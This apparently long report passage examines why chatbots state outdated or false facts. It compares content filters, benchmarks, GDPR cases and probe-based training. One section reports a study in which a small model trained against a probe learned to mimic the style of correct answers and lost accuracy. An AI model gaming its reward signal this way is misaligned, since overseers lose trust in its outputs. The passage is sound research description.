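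Some outdated answers included a recent date. Qwen's answer listed the iPhone 16 as Apple's current model "as of July 2026", ten months after the iPhone 17 came out. Mistral's answer gave the 2026 price of Germany's monthly public transport pass as €49, when it was €63. An "as of" date is useful only if a program copies it from the source's record, because a date generated by the model can make an old fact look current.

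## Coverage compared with filters for offensive and personal content

Most checks for factual errors need something to compare an answer with, such as a web page with a reliable date. Two older kinds of filter usually need only the text: content filters, which are classifiers that block or flag offensive or dangerous text, and personal-data filters, which find and remove names, addresses, numbers and similar details. This difference helps explain why false statements get through systems that reliably stop slurs.

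### What the categories include

OpenAI offers developers a free moderation service that scores text and, for some categories, images. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists the service's 13 categories. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* defines 14 for Llama Guard, a family of open models that label a prompt or an answer "safe" or "unsafe". According to the model card that NVIDIA reproduces, Llama Guard's categories follow a list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. That list has 12 categories.

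| Subject | OpenAI | Llama Guard | MLCommons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and crime | Violence, graphic violence, illicit acts, violent illicit acts | Violent crimes, non-violent crimes | Same as Llama Guard |
| Sex | Sexual content, sexual content about minors | Sexual content, sex crimes, child exploitation | Same as Llama Guard |
| Hate and harassment | Hate, threatening hate, harassment, threatening harassment | Hate | Hate |
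| Self-harm | Self-harm, intent, instructions | Self-harm | Suicide and self-harm |
| Weapons of mass destruction | None | Indiscriminate weapons | Indiscriminate weapons |
| Private information | None | Privacy | Privacy |
| Copyright and similar rights | None | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Attacks on software tools | None | Code interpreter abuse | None |
| Closest to false statements | None | Defamation, elections, specialized advice | Defamation, specialized advice (including elections) |

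Llama Guard's defamation category covers provably false statements that are likely to damage a living person's reputation. Its elections category covers incorrect information about how elections work, such as the time or place of voting. Its specialized advice category covers financial, medical or legal advice, whether right or wrong, so it includes both correct and dangerous doses of a medicine.

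The false claims in the sample answer about Pennsylvania fit none of these categories. Naming Tom Wolf as governor doesn't harm Wolf's reputation, and it isn't a statement about how elections work. The wrong registration deadlines that Claude gave for a Michigan district do fit the elections category, but that doesn't ensure Llama Guard would detect them. It receives only its instructions and the conversation, so it could recognize a wrong deadline only if it had learned the right one in training.

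Filters also detect some of the categories they cover better than others. In OpenAI's tests, the moderation service scored 0.95 on sexual content and 0.64 on threatening harassment. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds and has a maximum of 1.0. Rare categories tend to score lower on this measure, so some of the gap may come from how common each category was in the test data.

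### Forty tools in an open catalogue

Mozilla.ai maintains any-guardrail, a software library that runs many filters through one interface. Its catalogue, *Guardrails*, sorts 40 entries by main purpose.

| Main purpose | Entries |
|---|---|
| Content safety | 17 |
| Prompt injection (text that tries to hijack the model's instructions) | 11 |
| General judges, which apply criteria that the developer writes | 9 |
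| Personal data | 1 |
| Hallucination | 1 |
| Off-topic text | 1 |

The hallucination entry is a detector that marks unsupported words in the output of systems with retrieval. The descriptions of three other entries also mention grounding or hallucination. No description mentions searching for evidence or checking how old a source is.

Personal data has the same count as error detection, with one dedicated entry and three others that mention it. The catalogue therefore covers content safety more than almost everything else, including both error detection and personal-data filtering. Entry counts don't measure how many developers use each tool or how well it works. The catalogue is also incomplete, with no entry for groundedness checkers such as MiniCheck or HHEM.

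In the index from Guardrails AI, which ranks the company's own products first, the top scores are 0.77 for hallucination detectors, 0.72 for content filters and 0.65 for personal-data filters. Each score comes from different test data, so they don't show that hallucinations are the easiest of the three to detect.

### One model tested on both tasks

IBM's Granite Guardian allows a closer comparison because the same model checks for harmful content and for groundedness. It receives the text and a definition of one risk, then answers "yes" or "no". Its score comes from the probabilities of those two answers, after adding up variants such as "Yes" and "yes":

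*Risk* = *p*(yes) / (*p*(yes) + *p*(no))

*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) reports AUROCs of 0.871 for harmful content and 0.854 for groundedness with the 8-billion-parameter version. Padhi and colleagues computed the harm figure on pooled examples from several datasets, but averaged the AUROCs of nine datasets for groundedness. Averaging their eight separate results for harm gives about 0.90, so the model was somewhat better at detecting harm than the headline figures suggest.

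Results for the current version, which IBM released in April 2026, are harder to compare because they use different metrics. Ollama's page *Granite Guardian 4.1* lists an F1 score of 0.79 for harmful content and a balanced accuracy of 76.0% for groundedness. F1, unlike balanced accuracy, depends on how common harmful examples are in the test. MiniCheck-7B, a specialized groundedness checker of similar size, scored 77.4% on the same groundedness test, LLM-AggreFact, so a general-purpose filter can come close to a specialist. On harmful content, the new version scored slightly lower than version 3.3, which had an F1 of 0.81.

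The two checks need different inputs. The model can check any text for profanity, which IBM defines as offensive language or insults. To check groundedness, a developer also has to supply documents, according to Mozilla.ai's page *GraniteGuardian*.

Developers can also write their own criteria, such as "the text contains a false statement". Granite Guardian would then rely only on what it learned in training, which could be outdated, just like the chatbot's knowledge.

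### Requests to write misinformation

Some guard models do flag requests for false articles. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (Khan, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GlobalLies, a set of 440 request templates based on false claims that circulated in eight regions in 2025. A typical template asks for an article stating that a vaccine developed in a certain country causes infertility. The researchers filled in names from 195 countries, produced the requests in eight languages and gave all 669,280 to three generations of Llama Guard. The table shows the share each one flagged as unsafe.

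| Model | English | Igbo | Six other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 4% | 1% | 0% to 6% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 6% | 2% | 4% to 10% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 43% | 9% | 32% to 50% |

Khan and colleagues attribute the jump mainly to the defamation category, which the older versions lacked. Many false claims still fit no category. For example, one request asked for an article about how full-time jobs declined throughout Joe Biden's presidency. That claim is false, but it is about the economy, so it counts as neither defamation nor misinformation about voting.

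Because every request was supposed to be for a false article, the test measures recall but not false alarms. A guard that flagged every request for an article critical of a politician could score well without detecting any falsehoods. Filling in new names can also make a false claim true. One template is a request for an article about two cases of Marburg virus in a given country. Filling in "Tanzania" makes the claim match an outbreak in early 2025 with two laboratory-confirmed cases.

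A filter that classifies only requests cannot detect an honest error that first appears in the model's answer. A request for an article stating that a vaccine causes infertility contains the false claim and makes the user's purpose fairly clear, but the question "Who is the governor of Pennsylvania?" gives the filter nothing to flag. Llama Guard can also classify answers, but the outdated answer "The governor is Tom Wolf" has the same form as a correct one and shows no sign of ill intent.

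Khan and colleagues also gave the writing model retrieved evidence to check the claim against. This reduced the share of false articles it wrote by up to 53%, although the benefit varied widely between languages and regions. Evidence helps because it bears on whether the claim is true, while Llama Guard's categories mostly concern the claim's subject.

### What the text alone can settle

One explanation for the gap in coverage is that a filter can usually recognize offensive content or personal data from the text alone, while whether a claim is true also depends on the world and the date. For example, the sentence "The governor of Pennsylvania is Tom Wolf" was true on January 16, 2023, and false on January 18, because Josh Shapiro took office on January 17. Any fixed filter that reads only the text gives the sentence the same label on both days, so it is wrong on one of them. A larger filter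 would have the same problem unless it also received the date and some record of who held office.

An insult is normally still an insult two days later. Personal details often have a recognizable form. A US Social Security number has nine digits, and the last digit of a payment card number is a check digit calculated from the others. A personal-data filter can look for such patterns without knowing whom a number belongs to.

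A filter for personal content can flag a number without checking whether it is real. In one of IBM's examples, a user offers "my SSN" followed by an 11-digit number, and Granite Guardian flags the message as containing a Social Security number. The flag is sensible because the user seems to be sharing private information, but a fact checker would have to reject the number because no Social Security number has 11 digits.

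Some factual errors are also exceptions to this division, though they are a small part of what chatbots get wrong. Contradictions and wrong sums are visible in the text, and a lookup can show whether a software package or court case exists.

### When an exact filter can exist

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) states the limit mathematically. It defines a policy as a set *B* of forbidden outputs, and a guard as a program that reads an output and either blocks it or lets it pass. An exact guard blocks every output in *B* and no others.

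Their main theorem assumes that the model could produce any finite text. An exact guard then exists if and only if *B* is decidable, which means that some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines whether a text is in *B*. The proof works in both directions:

1. If such an algorithm exists, the guard can run it on each output, and the guard is exact.
2. If an exact guard exists, its verdicts determine whether any given text is in *B*, so the guard provides such an algorithm. The guard may also look at the user's prompt. In that case, a program first searches for a prompt that can lead to the text. The search always succeeds because the model could produce any text.

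If *B* is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, a programmer could make it exact by adding a list of exceptions, which the theorem rules out.

A list of banned phrases is decidable because a program can search any text for them, but a rule against false statements of arithmetic is undecidable. These statements are about whole numbers, use addition and multiplication, and can include phrases such as "for every number". Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no algorithm can sort all of them into true and false. Many individual statements are still easy to check, including any ordinary sum, and an algorithm can settle all statements that use addition but not multiplication.

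The theorem doesn't apply directly to a chatbot with a maximum answer length. Such a chatbot has a finite number of possible outputs, so in principle a huge table with the right verdict for each output could serve as an exact guard, though the theorem gives no method for filling in the table.

The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error rate. For any fraction δ of outputs that an operator will tolerate wrongly blocking, some finite set of texts accounts for more than 1 − δ of the model's output. A filter could pass the permitted texts in that set and block everything else. It would never pass a forbidden text, and it would wrongly block less than a fraction δ of outputs. The theorem therefore allows a filter that makes one mistake in a million outputs, although someone would still have to find out which texts in the set are permitted.

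The theorem is less useful than the argument about dates for explaining outdated claims. In the theorem, a policy is a fixed set of texts, so a rule against naming the wrong current governor would correspond to a new set every time a governor took office. With an up-to-date list of governors, it is easy to decide whether a text belongs to the current set. Obtaining that list is the hard part, and no result about computability helps with it.

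Amer and colleagues distinguish rules about wording from certain rules about meaning or effect. A phrase list is decidable, but a rule about the effect of a message may not be. They prove this for an imaginary reader who carries out any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory, and they note that it is not a theorem about persuading people. Most of what people call offensive depends on meaning, so the theorem does not show that offensive content is easier to detect than false content.

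### Offense and privacy depend on context

People disagree about what is offensive, so offense can't always be identified from the text alone. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three guard models and four filters for training data on web sentences that mention gender or regional origin. Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided which ones they would remove. They would have kept 91.3% of those that a guard model had flagged.

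This figure doesn't mean that nine in ten flags are wrong in normal use. The 500 sentences included extra cases where the systems disagreed, and the guard models were built to judge conversations rather than single sentences from web pages. The students also agreed with each other only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.46. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.)

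The guard models also disagreed with each other. Llama Guard 3 had a kappa of 0.34 with one of the other two and 0.30 with the other. Some flags seemed to depend on subject matter. A film review that describes a drag queen can share vocabulary with an attack on one. Among sentences that at least one training-data filter had flagged, Llama Guard 3 flagged 38% of those mentioning transgender people and 22% of those mentioning cisgender people.

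Padhi and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in Granite Guardian. Whether a text is harmful can depend on who wrote it, why, and in what setting, and the model often has none of this information.

Privacy depends on context too. A street address is harmless on a pharmacy's website but can be dangerous in a post about someone who has fled a violent partner. A patient's diagnosis is appropriate in a letter between doctors but not in a message to the patient's employer. Llama Guard's privacy category covers sensitive information about "private individuals", but a text may not show whether the person it names is one. A person's status can also change, for example when a politician leaves public life.

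These objections weaken the contrast but don't remove it. The context needed to judge whether a text is offensive or private is often in the conversation or already known to the operator, such as whether the product's users are children. An operator can also write a policy for disputed cases and test a filter against it, but a policy can't determine whether a factual claim is true, such as the claim that Tom Wolf is governor. On the other hand, new evidence can often settle a disagreement about whether a claim is true, while two people who know all the facts may still disagree about whether a joke is offensive. Offense is therefore easier to detect than factual error in clear cases, but in many other cases people don't agree on what is offensive.

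### Names that ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". They soon found other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it removed that block within days.

ChatGPT made false statements about both Hood and Turley in 2023. It wrote that Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. In fact, Hood had reported the bribery and was never charged. It also described a sexual harassment complaint against Turley, a US law professor, and cited a newspaper article about it. Neither the complaint nor the article existed. OpenAI didn't publish its reasons for blocking each name, but it probably blocked these two to prevent ChatGPT from repeating the false claims.

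A block on a name is an exact guard in Amer and colleagues' sense, since a program can search any text for a fixed string. But it enforces the rule "never write this name", which is a poor substitute for "never write this false claim". It also blocked every true sentence about Hood, including that he exposed the bribery, and every sentence about anyone else called Brian Hood. It would have missed a false claim about "the mayor who went to prison for bribery", because that phrase doesn't contain the name. Anyone could also interrupt a conversation by placing a blocked name in a document or image that ChatGPT had to read.

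OpenAI could have checked claims about Hood against reliable sources, but that would have required a search and a judgment for each claim. The filter only had to match a string, which is probably why it was appealing as a quick fix.

### The accuracy principle in European law

Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Organizations that process personal data must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccuracies without delay, and Article 16 gives people the right to demand a correction. The accuracy principle applies to both fabricated and outdated claims, but only if they are about an identifiable living person. It would cover a false statement that Tom Wolf is still governor of Pennsylvania, but not a wrong number of seats in the state's General Assembly.

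In April 2024, the Vienna-based privacy organization noyb tested the principle by filing a complaint with the Austrian data protection authority after ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. OpenAI said it could block information in response to prompts containing the person's name, but only by blocking everything else about the person too. Users encountered the same crude remedy seven months later.

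OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. In May 2024, a task force of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, considered such warnings useful but not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle, because users are likely to take what ChatGPT writes about people as fact.

In March 2025, noyb filed a second complaint, in Norway, about a much more serious error. A Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, had asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. This was false, but the answer also included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. noyb asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model.

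The filters described above would have handled this answer badly. A personal-data filter might have removed the name and the town, which were correct, and left the invented murders. The false accusation fits Llama Guard's defamation category, but Holmen was not a public figure, so a guard model would probably have lacked the information to identify it as false. A search could have found that no news report or court record mentioned such a crime, but a checker with three verdicts might still have returned only "not enough information", as it would for the invented Keystone Statehouse Census.

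By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story when asked about Holmen. noyb argued that this was not enough, because the false information might remain in the model's parameters. Regulators differ on whether parameters count as personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a language model does not store personal data, so people's rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs. The European Data Protection Board concluded in December 2024 that the answer depends on the model, and that authorities should assess case by case whether someone could extract personal data from it.

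The disagreement affects which remedies would satisfy the law. If only outputs count, an operator could comply by checking claims about people as the chatbot makes them. If the parameters count too, the operator might also have to change or retrain the model.

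## What checks before release can show

A developer can test a model for false and outdated statements before the public uses it. The case for testing early rests on four premises:

1. An error that testers find before release misleads no users.
2. Testers can afford slow and expensive verification, because they check a fixed set of answers once.
3. Different models can answer the same questions, so their results are comparable.
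4. The developer can train away a fault that the tests reveal.

Finding an error protects users only if the developer then fixes it or delays the release. The argument about cost is stronger. DeepFact-Eval, the careful checker for research reports, cost $1.16 per claim. At that price, checking 10,000 claims once would cost $11,600, but checking a chatbot that gives a million answers a day, with ten claims in each, would cost $11.6 million a day. The other two premises depend on how tests score answers and on what happens when a developer trains against a detector.

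### Three tests of factual knowledge

SimpleQA Verified, which Google researchers released in 2025, is a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA. A language model marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If a model attempts *A* of *N* questions and gets *C* right, its score is the harmonic mean of *C*/*N* and *C*/*A*, which simplifies to

*F1* = 2*C* / (*N* + *A*)

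Google's FACTS suite, also from 2025, has four parts: questions to answer from memory, questions that need a web search, questions about images, and requests to answer from a supplied document. Its overall score is the average accuracy on the four parts. When the benchmarks launched, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on SimpleQA Verified, 55.6 out of 100, and Gemini 3 Pro had the best score on FACTS, 68.8%. Google has since replaced both models.

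AA-Omniscience has results for current models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, launched it in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes the current version, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. It has two main measures:

*Net score* = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

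*Hallucination rate* = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The second measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

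The formula leaves out the questions a model got right, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of its answers are wrong. The table gives shares of all questions. Artificial Analysis publishes some of these figures, and the rest follow from its formulas, with small rounding errors.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or no answer | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |
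| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

Fable guesses at a higher rate than Opus but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Fable, so its wrong answers must make up between 12% and 21% of the total.

A low guessing rate is also easy to achieve. A model that declined every question would score 0%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates at 8%. The rate varies with settings such as reasoning effort. At high effort, Gemini 4 Carbon guessed on 11% of the questions it could not answer, compared with 4% at medium effort.

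### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess partly because most tests reward it. A typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected scores are

Guess: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

"I don't know": 0

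Guessing is therefore worthwhile even when the model has a 1% chance of being right. Artificial Analysis (2025) makes the same argument and adds that the incentive affects the companies that train the models.

If a wrong answer loses *k* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). AA-Omniscience deducts one point, so guessing raises the expected score only when *p* is above 50%. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, which is 3 points for a threshold of 75% and 9 points for 90%.

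The FACTS average includes no deduction for wrong answers. SimpleQA Verified includes a mild one, since an extra guess raises F1 if its chance of being right is greater than half the current F1. For example, a model with an F1 of 60% gains by guessing whenever its chance of being right is above 30%.

The size of the deduction can change which model ranks first. The table applies four deductions to the AA-Omniscience results.

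| Model | None | 1 point | 3 points | 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | **79** | **67** | 43 | −29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 54 | **44** | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 46 | 42 | **29** |

With a deduction of 3 points, the gap between Fable and the two Gemini models is too small to mean much, given the rounding. With a deduction of 9, Argon moves from last place to first. Models might decline more questions if the instructions warned them of a large deduction, so the last two columns may be unfair to models that guess often. A medical service and a quiz app would still have good reason to prefer different models.

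Guessing rates can fall without a loss of knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the rate for OpenAI's models dropped from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. But on the current version of the test, the rate rose from 50% with GPT-6 Astra to 59% with its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Better grading would do little to reduce outdated claims. A model that assigns 95% probability to Tom Wolf still being governor of Pennsylvania will give that answer under any of these deductions.

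### Figures from the developers

Developers publish their own results in system cards, reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, both from October 2026, each have a section on hallucinations and another on cases flagged by users. Flagged cases have an advantage over invented questions because they come from real use, but they include only problems that a user noticed. Someone who asks for the governor's name may not realize that the answer names a former governor.

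Published hallucination rates can change soon after release, as they did when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the announcement. OpenAI first gave Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2%, changed it to 2% later that day, and had restored 4.2% by the next evening. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, setup and run.

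Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card barely described the test and did not give the number of test items. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether 2% and 4.2% differ by more than chance. The margin of error around 4.2% would be about 2.8 points with 200 items, which is wide enough to include 2%, but only 1.2 points with 1,000 items.

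OpenAI's 4.2% and Artificial Analysis' 51% are for the same model, but the two tests used different questions and probably different denominators. Both tests showed a large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, so the improvement is more credible than either figure is as an estimate of how often the model is wrong.

### Training against a detector

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. Using it to reduce factual errors requires a verdict on a huge number of outputs, and a checker that searches the web is expensive at that scale. *Features as Rewards* describes RLFR (reinforcement learning from feature rewards), a method from the company Goodfire that replaces most of the searching with probes, the small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. It was tested on Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google:

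1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, using web search, labels the claims in Gemma's long answers as supported or false.
2. Two probes learn from the labels. One finds claims, and the other estimates the chance that each is false.
3. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma decides whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a short passage that does so.
4. Two more probes grade the passage, one for retractions and one for corrections. They read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma.
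5. The grade, multiplied by scores for being legible and on topic, becomes the reward.

Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Using Gemini with web search would have cost an estimated $344,000.

The trained model, run with its probes and choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction, was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original. The reduction has three parts:

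| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Corrections left in the answer prevent later errors | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions deal with the flagged errors | 13 |

If a developer released the trained model without the probes, only the 10 points would remain. The original model achieved about 31% with the probes and corrections but no reinforcement learning. Most of the 58% therefore depends on a runtime check, so the result is only modest evidence that developers can train factual errors away before release.

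The 10-point gain does not seem to come from saying less, since the trained model made 63.4 claims per answer and the original made 63.6. Most scores on standard tests barely moved, although one general knowledge test, MMLU, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. A larger concern is that Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, so the evaluation would count any mistakes Gemini makes consistently as successes. Goodfire's researchers checked samples by hand to limit this problem.

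The method is also unlikely to remove many outdated claims. Its probes learn to recognize false claims in general, and a similar probe, SAPLMA, did little better than chance at detecting facts that had changed since training.

### When the model learns to please the probe

A Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), shows how training against a probe can fail. It used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on arithmetic puzzles. Each puzzle gives three or four numbers and a target, and the model must write an equation that uses every number once and reaches the target. A program can check the result exactly.

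Yeung and Ramaswamy's probe distinguished correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC of 0.98. When the model was not trained on the probe's scores, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 attempts raised accuracy from 55% to 67%. When the system answered only the half of the puzzles with the highest scores, it was right 98% of the time. But when they used the score as the reward in training, accuracy fell by 25 percentage points, because the model had learned to imitate features of style and structure that used to accompany correct solutions.

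Goodfire attributes its better result partly to running the probe on a frozen copy of the model. In *Features as Rewards*, the model in training can raise its reward only by changing what it writes. In the student project, the probe read the activations of the model in training, so the model could also raise its reward by changing those activations. The frozen copy can't be the whole explanation, because a model can still imitate the style of correct answers in the text that the copy reads.

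RLFR also used a different reward. It graded short corrections rather than whole answers, and multiplied the probe's grade by two other scores. Yeung and Ramaswamy found that multiplying their probe's score by the exact checker's result prevented the collapse, because wrong solutions then received little reward, whatever their style. RLFR's extra scores are a weaker safeguard because they do not measure whether a correction is true.

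Model size may also matter. At half a billion parameters, 87% of the puzzle model's outputs contained more than one answer, which gave the model an obvious structure to exploit. At 1.5 billion parameters, fewer than 0.1% did, but the students did not repeat the reward experiment at that size. Neither study varied these differences one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

*Features as Rewards* also kept the probes that detect false claims out of the reward. These probes still worked on the trained model, with a precision of 85% and a recall of 56%. A developer who trains against one detector should likewise test the trained model with another that was not used in training.

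### Test questions and real questions

AA-Omniscience tests recall, but many chatbots search the web before answering, which can change how the products rank. Gemini 4 guesses far less than Claude Opus 5.5 on AA-Omniscience, but in Search Engine World's July test of recently changed facts, Claude gave no outdated or wrong answers out of 100 and Gemini gave 16. In the October test of voting questions, one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated. The model versions and dates differed, so the comparison is rough, but a good result on one kind of question doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

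A test can also miss errors that are rare but affect many people. If testers find no errors in 1,000 randomly chosen claims, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a chatbot that makes ten million claims a day would make 30,000 errors a day.

Models may also have seen the test questions during training. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on its public and private questions. The average difference was 0.2 points, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.99, so memorized questions do not seem to distort this test much.

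### Results and answer keys that go out of date

A test result shows how accurate a model's answers were on the date of the test. Suppose a model correctly names the holders of 1,000 offices that change hands every eight years on average. By the history formula for predicting change, about 120 of those answers will be wrong a year later, even though the model has not changed. A developer would have to repeat the test or monitor answers after release to notice the errors.

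The test's answers also go out of date. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a benchmark from 2023 that lists China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers "India" loses a point.

They used a language model to pick out the time-sensitive questions in five benchmarks, then searched the web for the current answers in July 2025. For each question, *y* is the benchmark's answer, *y*\* is the current answer and *ŷ* is the model's answer. They define three measures:

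- The dataset drift score is the share of time-sensitive questions where *y* differs from *y*\*.
- The evaluation misleading rate is the share where *ŷ* matches *y*\* but not *y*, so the benchmark penalizes a current answer.
- The temporal alignment gap is the share where *ŷ* matches *y*\* minus the share where *ŷ* matches *y*. It is positive when outdated labels cost the model more points than they give it.

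The last column of the table is GPT-4o-mini's misleading rate multiplied by the share of questions that are time-sensitive. It estimates the share of all questions on which the benchmark wrongly penalizes the model.

| Benchmark | Time-sensitive questions | Drift score | Misleading rate, GPT-4o-mini | Share of whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2% | 37% | 20% | 0.4% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 14% | 64% | 17% | 2.4% |
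| Natural Questions (2019) | 10% | 24% | 24% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 20% | 37% | 23% | 4.5% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11% | 28% | 22% | 2.5% |

The drift score for BoolQ, the highest of the five, conflicts with the paper's other figures. GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 78% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions. If 64% of the labels were outdated, at least 42% of the model's answers would be current but marked wrong, not the reported 17%. The drift scores for BoolQ and Natural Questions also match another model's accuracy on the same questions to two decimal places, which suggests a copying mistake.

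The misleading rates are a better guide, though they are probably somewhat too high. People who reviewed a sample of the search results found that about 10% were wrong, and a wrong result can look like a changed fact. An effect of 0.4% to 4.5% of a whole benchmark is small compared with the gaps between strong and weak models, but it could easily reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores.

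The temporal alignment gap was positive in 70% of the comparisons between a model and a benchmark, so outdated labels usually lowered models' scores more than they raised them. Old reading passages had the opposite effect. Jiang and colleagues tested models on BoolQ with and without the passage it supplies for each question. Qwen2.5-7B's gap was +2.7 points without the passages and −12.2 with them, because the passages led it to outdated answers that the benchmark marked as correct.

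Test designers can keep an answer key valid by putting a date in each question, as in "Who was governor of Pennsylvania in 2022?" But a model that still names Tom Wolf as the current governor will answer that question correctly, so the test no longer measures whether the model is up to date.

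## What checks at run time can do, and at what cost

A runtime check tests an individual answer while the system is in use. Unlike a test before release, it can use the user's real question, the documents the system fetched for that question, and the current date.

### What only a runtime check can use

People don't write questions the way test designers do. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports "acute fragility under imperfect prompts" in an audit of six commercial chatbots on emerging news. Conversations also run for several turns. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) describes a study backed by UNESCO and University College London in which all 15 models abandoned accurate answers about the climate after users pushed back. The models would have passed a test that asked each question once. Developers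 can test for this weakness before release, so the argument for run-time checks is strongest for questions and conversations that nobody anticipated.

The documents can also differ between users and over time. A chatbot with web search may retrieve one set of pages in March and another in June, and a test before release covers only the pages the search returned during the test. A runtime check can compare the answer with the pages actually used, but it will miss errors that those pages support.

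The date matters because some claims become false after testing ends. When the UK consumer organization Which? tested chatbots on money questions, ChatGPT directed users to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists, and Copilot gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. A runtime check can catch such claims, but it needs current evidence as well as the date. Niwa and colleagues found that telling verifiers the date hardly changed the verifiers' accuracy.

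Some bad answers contain no false claim for a detector to flag. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) examined chatbots' answers to general questions in English about voting in the US. It rated 6% of answers outdated, 6% inaccurate and 16% incomplete or unclear. An incomplete answer might be entirely true but leave out a deadline or a way of proving identity. To catch this, a checker would need a list of what a full answer should contain, which is easier to write in advance for a known subject such as voter registration.

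### The same questions every day for ten weeks

A model's answer to the same question can also change from one day to the next. Full Fact, a UK fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading AI models every day for ten weeks. Its staff rated the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026. The subjects ranged from simple facts to contested issues such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The five criteria were factual accuracy, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

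Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central false claims about the more sensitive civic subjects. However, models repeatedly presented old policies or figures as current, and rules for one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations. Clear inconsistencies were rarer, occurring in a handful of cases, including one where a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

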